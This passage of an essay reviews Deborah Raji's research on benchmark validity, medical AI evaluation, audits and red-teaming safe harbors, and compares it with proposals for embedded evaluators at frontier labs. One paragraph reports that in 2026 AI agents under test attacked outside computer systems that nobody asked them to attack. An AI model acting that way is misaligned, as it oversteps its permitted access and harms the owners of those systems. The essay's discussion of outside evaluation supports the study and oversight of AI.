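Studying errors can reveal faults that an average score hides. Translation software that drops a "not" loses few points but reverses the meaning of the sentence. Error studies give detailed results that are hard to turn into a ranking. Raji and colleagues count this as an advantage, though a hospital choosing between two products might want a ranking.

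Raji also worked with Liao, Taori and others on *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), a review of how benchmarks go wrong in practice. It examines 107 survey papers from fields including computer vision, language processing and recommender systems. It distinguishes internal validity, whether a result is sound on the benchmark, from external validity, whether progress carries over to other problems.

Internal problems were common. About 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a popular image benchmark, had duplicates in the training data, and models scored up to 14% worse without the duplicates. In recommender systems, a well-tuned older method beat all the newer ones. But follow-up studies found little or no overfitting to the test sets of ImageNet and several other benchmarks. This had been a widespread worry because researchers had reused the same test sets for as long as a decade, which ought to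 favor models that merely suit those particular items.

External validity was harder to establish. Software that seemed to recognize collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to detect the drains that doctors insert to treat them. When researchers excluded the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20% on the cases that mattered clinically. Models that scored higher on ImageNet were no more likely to do well on chest X-rays. Liao and colleagues randomly sampled 140 papers from four leading conferences. Of the 103 that used benchmarks, more than 65% relied on three datasets or fewer, so readers had little basis for judging whether the gains would transfer.

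Raji has also written about how researchers collect, report and teach about data. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2021), by Paullada, Raji and colleagues, surveys faults in machine learning datasets, including groups of people who are left out and cues that let a model answer without doing the task. *REFORMS*, by Raji and 18 other researchers, sets reporting standards for science that uses machine learning. Its appendix lists a review of 24 papers on predicting premature birth, which found that 21 had leakage, meaning that information about the answers had slipped into training. In 2020 Raji published *The Discomfort of Death Counts*, on mourning through distorted COVID-19 statistics, and an essay in *MIT Technology Review* on how data encodes racism. *You Can't Sit With Us* (2021), written with Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and Razvan Amironesei, reviews college courses on AI ethics and criticizes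 computer scientists for teaching the subject without serious input from the humanities and social sciences.

### Medical exams and hospital patients

In *It's Time to Bench the Medical Exam Benchmark* (2025), Raji and two co-authors argue that medical exam questions can't measure clinical ability. Hospitals want language models to summarize conversations, draft prescriptions and talk to patients, which a multiple-choice exam doesn't test. A review cited in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* found that only 5% of evaluations of language models in health care used real patient data. Raji told Science News that exams are popular partly because they are easy to download and run. She wants hospitals to publish lists of the AI products they use and share anonymized records of how staff use them, so that researchers can build tests from those records.

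In The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024), Emily Bender, who co-wrote the museum paper, worried that people would treat a model's exam score as a credential for giving medical advice. Google answered that a good benchmark result "is not enough" and that AI does not replace doctors.

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, put the criticism to a test. Raji was one of the co-authors. They took MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, and identified the drug or diagnosis that answered each one. They then matched every question to ten notes from a large academic hospital in which a doctor had reached the same answer. For each model they calculated

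α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the matching exam question).

If success on the exam carried over perfectly, α would be 100%.

| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

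GPT-4 got 28% of the hospital cases right overall, and 29% of those where it had already answered the matching exam question correctly. A correct exam answer was therefore almost no help in predicting whether it would get the case right. For some other models the second rate was up to 14 points higher than the first, so the exam had a little predictive value. But it did not predict how the models ranked on the hospital cases. Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between exam and hospital scores as modest, but the rank correlation across the seven models in the table is about −0.04.

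Seven models are too few to settle the matter, and all of them are now old. GPT-4 also often failed to answer when given real notes, which lowered its score without showing that it lacked the knowledge. Two patients with the same diagnosis may differ in every other way, so some of the matches were probably poor.

A much larger comparison produced results more favorable to the exams. Kim and Yoon (2025) collected 702 clinical evaluations of 85 language models from 168 studies and found a rank correlation of 0.59 between benchmark scores and clinical performance. Benchmark scores correlated considerably more strongly with one another, which could mean that the benchmarks partly measure a general skill at taking exams. An exam score is therefore some evidence of clinical ability, but poor grounds for choosing between two models with similar scores.

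Newer models score close to 100% on the licensing exam. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which Google's Gemini led on licensing questions with 97.4%. In open-ended medical conversations, OpenAI's GPT led with 88.0% and Gemini scored 79.3%. OpenEvidence, a specialized medical tool, scored 89.6% on the exam questions and 62.6% in the conversations.

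OpenEvidence's makers had earlier announced a perfect score on the licensing exam. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, asks whether people would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative if the tool had done badly. Critics of benchmarks face the same question when a test produces a result they like. The fair approach is to decide what a test measures before seeing the scores, and researchers have begun to check more often what benchmarks measure. The Stanford AIMS Lab lists a 2026 study that assessed the construct validity of 56 benchmarks by checking whether each agreed with other tests of the same ability and didn't agree with tests of unrelated abilities. Medical Economics (2026) reported on BRIDGE, a benchmark drawn from real clinical data, where researchers blamed a drop in performance on the models' weak grasp of health care language.

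### Testing systems in use

Even a valid test of a model may not show whether using it helps anyone. For example, a school may accurately predict which students will drop out but have nothing to offer them. Raji's recent work with Benjamin Recht and others addresses this problem. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should treat an automated decision system as a change in policy and study the prediction, what the official decides after seeing it, and what then happens to the person. Raji is also first author of a related 2026 preprint, *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, listed by Princeton University. She and Recht taught a graduate course on evaluating machine learning in spring 2025.

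An experiment is the obvious way to study that sequence, but the people using the system complicate it. In a trial, a judge might see risk scores for a randomly chosen half of the defendants. After a run of high scores, the judge may become stricter with everyone, including defendants without scores. The algorithm has then influenced the comparison group too, so the trial misestimates its effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) works through several models of how people use predictions and finds that each breaks the usual assumption that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's result.

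*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), also with Raji and Recht, proposes letting people report problems with a particular AI system and looking for patterns across the reports. This could catch failures that no tester had thought of. But like other complaint systems, it would miss people who don't report.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is an example of good evidence that an AI system works. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group,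 but that difference was not statistically significant. The trial tested doctors and software working together on actual patients, much as Liu and colleagues recommend. Its result is strong evidence against the claim that medical AI generally doesn't work, but it doesn't show that a different product would work, or that the same one would work in a hospital that uses it without a radiologist.

General-purpose AI has improved even faster. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The best agent's work was at least as good as a human professional's on 2.5% of them. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2, at a high-effort setting, scored 41.3%, against about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who concluded from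 the 2025 result that AI agents were useless for freelance work would have been badly out of date 13 months later.

The index's items are jobs that people wanted done, so it also avoids much of what Raji and colleagues disliked about GLUE. Researchers looking for better tests of the strongest models still draw on the group's 2021 paper, and *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) cites it.

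*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* is most persuasive as a rule that whoever sells or deploys a system should show that it works for the purpose at hand. That rule doesn't depend on AI failing most of the time, so it remains useful as the systems improve. By Anthropic's figures, Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of professional work on more than half of the index's projects, and a client can't tell from the score which jobs the model will get wrong.

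## Raji's case against existential-risk framing and voluntary safety checks

On September 13, 2023, Raji was one of 22 guests at the first AI Insight Forum, along with Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had planned nine of these private meetings to prepare for AI legislation. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, reports that more than 65 senators attended but could not ask questions, and that about 60% of the guests were well-known figures from technology companies.

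Raji described the meeting to *MIT Technology Review* later that month. According to a summary in Best of AI's *An inside look at Congress’s first AI regulation forum* (2023), she thought it did more to inform and rally people than to produce policy. She also worried that chief executives were overhyping AI, and wanted more people at the meeting who did not work for them. In October she put her position into the title of an essay for *The Atlantic*, *AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future*.

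Raji's writing and interviews support three independent claims: speculation about catastrophe distracts from present harm, it overstates what AI systems can do, and safety depends on the people and institutions around a model as well as on the model itself.

### Attention and exaggeration

Garrison Lovely interviewed Raji and Buolamwini for *Can Humanity Survive AI*, a 2024 article in *Jacobin*. Many AI ethics researchers told Lovely that talk of extinction wasted time and money at best and led to disastrous policies at worst. People worried about extinction replied that AI can harm people now and still threaten humanity later.

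That reply is logically correct but doesn't answer the complaint, which is about how legislators spend their time. In the Senate's forums, at least, catastrophic risk did not crowd out Raji's subjects. Schumer gave one of the nine forums to "doomsday scenarios," and only two senators besides the four hosts attended any of it. The fourth forum covered facial recognition, hiring, housing and health care, and its guests included Margaret Mitchell and Cathy O'Neil. Catastrophic risk hasn't led to much legislation either. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI bills in the United States have largely stalled.

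Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of the claim on the public in 2025. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants headlines about AI catastrophe, AI's immediate effects on society or AI's benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. Reading a headline takes very little attention, though, so the experiments can't show whether focusing on catastrophe diverts research grants or legislators' staff time from immediate harms.

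The charge of exaggeration is stronger. A chief executive who warns that a product might end the world is also telling investors that it is powerful. But companies can also profit from the opposite message. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who attended the doomsday forum, told Miller that the guests who put the chance of doom at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. Financial motives therefore don't show which side is exaggerating.

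Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now agrees with part of Raji's 2023 complaint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He argues that the situation has completely changed and that AI's growing ability to build its successors has sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. AI agents' success on freelance projects has also jumped since 2025, which makes "it doesn't work" a poor general answer to warnings about advanced AI. Raji's demand that companies prove their claims is as reasonable as it was in 2023, but companies can now meet it more often.

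### Safety beyond the model

Raji's third claim predates the arguments of 2023. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares safety researchers' categories with real accidents. Raji wrote it with Roel Dobbe, an engineer now at Delft University of Technology, while both were at the AI Now Institute. She left the institute in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared.

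They criticized *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential survey by Amodei and five co-authors. It defines an accident as a harmful and unexpected result from a system that a human designed for a particular task, and sorts problems by where the technical design process went wrong. One category is safe exploration, which means letting a system learn by trial and error without hurting anyone.

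Raji and Dobbe apply that category to a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a woman crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber was testing the car on public roads because the software still made mistakes, and had put an operator behind the wheel to catch them, but the operator was looking at a phone. News reports concentrated instead on the software's failure to identify the woman.

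This resembles a problem that safety researchers call absent supervision, where nobody is in a position to correct the system. A technical fix might be an alarm, or a car that stops when the operator looks away. Uber's managers could already check for inattention by reviewing operators' behavior on past trips, but investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that "they rarely did so." An auditor who tested only the software might have found the detection fault but missed the managers' failure to review trips regularly.

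Raji and Dobbe overstate the NTSB's finding when they write that it declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" to be the official cause. The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight, which it blamed on the safety culture, as contributing factors. The case still supports their main point, because better pedestrian detection would not have made the managers check on their staff.

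Raji and Dobbe also object to defining accidents by what the designer intended, because this leaves out harms to other people that a company may knowingly accept. They want the people affected to have a say in what counts as safe. They also want researchers to derive safety problems from real cases, because researchers who rely on theory alone tend to misjudge how engineers and users behave. This approach is limited, since past accidents can show that companies neglect their safeguards but provide little evidence about a kind of failure that no system has yet been capable of.

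### Raji's work with safety institutions

Raji has taken part in the work of organizations concerned with such failures. She was a delegate to Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, weeks after the *Atlantic* essay. In 2024 she spoke at the UK AI Safety Institute's conference on frontier safety frameworks, took part in the first meeting of the international network of such institutes, and gave a keynote called "Safety, By Any Other Name" at a safety workshop during ICML, a leading machine learning conference. She also lists herself as a member of an advisory group of the Canadian AI Safety Institute since 2025.

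Raji co-wrote the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, in which 96 experts assessed the risks of general-purpose AI, from bias to loss of control. Her former co-author Dobbe (2025) criticized the report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* for much the same fault that he and Raji had found in the 2016 survey.

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Raji also co-wrote, comes closest to a change in her position. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned it after vetoing a bill on catastrophic AI risk. It argues that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode, and that inaction could have severe consequences if the people warning of extreme AI risks are right. This differs from her advice to senators to concentrate on the present. But Raji was one of more than 20 contributors, and the report also recommends measures she had long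 wanted, including outside evaluation, legal protection for evaluators and a system for reporting harm.

Raji's recent work has kept to its earlier subjects. In a February 2026 talk listed by Bay Area Science, she used cases from health care and government to argue for supplementing benchmarks with incident reports, pilot experiments and simulations of how staff would use a system. She appears to have joined safety institutions more to broaden their definition of safety than because she came to share their forecasts.

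### When documented harm comes too late

Many safety researchers would accept everything Raji and Dobbe conclude about Uber and still object to basing policy mainly on documented failures. Regulators can learn from a car crash because the next one will probably be about as bad. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, they would have no later chance to apply what they learned.

The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a broader version of this argument in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He writes that recent experience has shown that merely reacting to technology is not enough. He wants ethicists to identify problems early enough to shape the technology, though he acknowledges that prediction is difficult. Russell thinks the burden of proof is on the doubters. He told Miller that people were entitled to be skeptical if they already knew how to keep very capable AI under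 control, but nobody at the forum claimed to know.

Russell's demand is reasonable for a company about to build such a system. It is less helpful to a legislator deciding how much to spend on this danger and how much on wrongful arrests, because many imaginable dangers are unsolved, and that doesn't indicate how likely any of them is.

Raji's methods allow for foresight, since her internal audit procedure has auditors list possible failures before any occur. An engineer who predicts how a smile detector will fail, for example, can test the prediction in an afternoon. Raji and the safety researchers disagree about how far a forecast can go beyond existing evidence before it should stop guiding policy.

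That gap narrowed in 2026, when AI agents that frontier labs were testing attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Anyone who wants policy to follow documented failures now has to include these. Amodei concedes that the most serious incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but fears that within 6 to 12 months similar, more capable agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The scale of future damage is still a forecast, so the incidents are much stronger evidence for checking labs' models and test procedures before release than for any particular chance of extinction.

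### Red-teaming and the safe harbor proposal

The labs already do some checks of their own, including red-teaming, which means looking for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Raji does not object to the technique, and her own audit procedure includes it.

Raji's objections to company-controlled audits apply when a lab runs a red-teaming exercise. The lab picks the testers, decides what they should look for and chooses what the public learns. If the testers find nothing, the result is also hard to interpret, because they may have been unlucky, rushed or looking in the wrong place. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Raji had already called for legal protection and help from regulators for outsiders who uncover harm, such as the firing of a good teacher over an automated rating.

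When outsiders test language models, their work looks like abuse. To find out whether a model will give dangerous instructions, a researcher has to ask for some, which usually breaks the company's terms of use. The company can then close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), and Raji signed the open letter supporting it. Companies would make a legal commitment not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical commitment to protect researchers' accounts from suspension. A company could let universities or nonprofits decide which researchers qualify, or offer a transparent appeal to anyone it suspends. Neither commitment would give researchers access to training data or unreleased models.

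Some labs already gave selected researchers special access, and some protected people who reported ordinary security flaws. Longpre and colleagues considered the access programs an inadequate substitute, partly because the companies chose who took part. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop in October 2024, seven months after the letter, where many speakers still called for both legal and technical protection.

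A safe harbor also requires someone to judge whether researchers are acting in good faith. A company worried about people who want to build weapons has a fair reason to ask who is requesting the instructions. That concern supports having an independent body vet researchers, which the proposal allows, rather than leaving the decision to the company whose flaws they might publish.

### Amodei's embedded evaluators

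In September 2026, Amodei offered much deeper access than the safe harbor letter had requested. He proposed that every frontier lab admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. His example of a suitable evaluator was METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic committed to the arrangement immediately, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the access would be permanent.

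*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law in November. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, and would limit how quickly companies could let AI improve its successors. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

| | Raji's proposals | Proposals from Amodei and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | A regulator or accreditation body could choose | The company, under a voluntary commitment; an assignment system under Anthropic's proposed rules |
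| Access | Legal access for vetted outsiders, including journalists and public interest groups | Continuous, employee-like access for an embedded team |
| Publication | Reports in a registry, with summaries for the public or approved readers | Evaluators report incidents; companies publish risk reports |
| Harms that count | Failures and discrimination in products people already use | Mainly catastrophic risks from the most capable models |

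The two sides are closest on who should choose the evaluator. As The Decoder reported, Anthropic published a framework in June 2026 that would require large developers to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. It would also have evaluators rated and assigned to companies, so that a lab couldn't shop for a lenient one. Raji and her Stanford co-authors recommended nearly the same thing in 2022 after studying other industries. If the lab pays the evaluator's fee, though, "no financial ties" can only mean no other financial ties. Paying evaluators from a common fund, as Raji and her colleagues proposed, is a better answer.

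Until such a law exists, the evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill. Amodei calls them third parties, but under the AI Now Institute's definition, an evaluator who signs a contract with a lab is a contracted auditor. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told CalMatters that evaluators had admitted to being careful because "we want them to let us back in" (republished in Lost Coast Outpost as *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, 2026). In September, Newsom signed two laws, one setting standards for organizations that verify AI systems and the other creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts whether the state should require embedded evaluators.

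Amodei's critics have focused on this dependence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, had rejected self-assessment a month before Amodei's first essay. By November, Amodei was also arguing that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. The remaining disagreement is over how much an arrangement designed by one of those companies is worth before Congress acts.

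Amodei's plan gives a few people more access than Raji's would. Employee-like access would let METR's staff examine training methods that no journalist with a customer account could see. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) places companies' self-assessments at the least independent end of its scale, though it notes that privileged access can make them thorough. Embedded evaluators are meant to combine that access with an outsider's independence. Raji's broader group of outsiders would know less about each model, but a company couldn't silence all of them by ending one contract.

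The right to publish matters most when an evaluator finds something embarrassing. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that even in Anthropic's very long safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." Evaluators can fix that only if they may publish what the company would leave out, including criticism that a duty to report incidents would not cover.

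The widest difference is over which harms count. Amodei's list of dangers includes loss of control, cyberattacks, biological weapons and economic disruption, and Anthropic's framework applies to models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. The kind of complaint system Raji favors would do little about a dangerous model that had never left the lab, because nobody outside would have anything to report. But an evaluator inside Anthropic can't see how a hospital's staff use Claude, or whether a state agency checks its output before cutting off someone's benefits. MiDAS, the system that wrongly accused thousands of people in Michigan of fraud, would have fallen outside the plan because no frontier lab built it and it was nowhere near capable enough to qualify.
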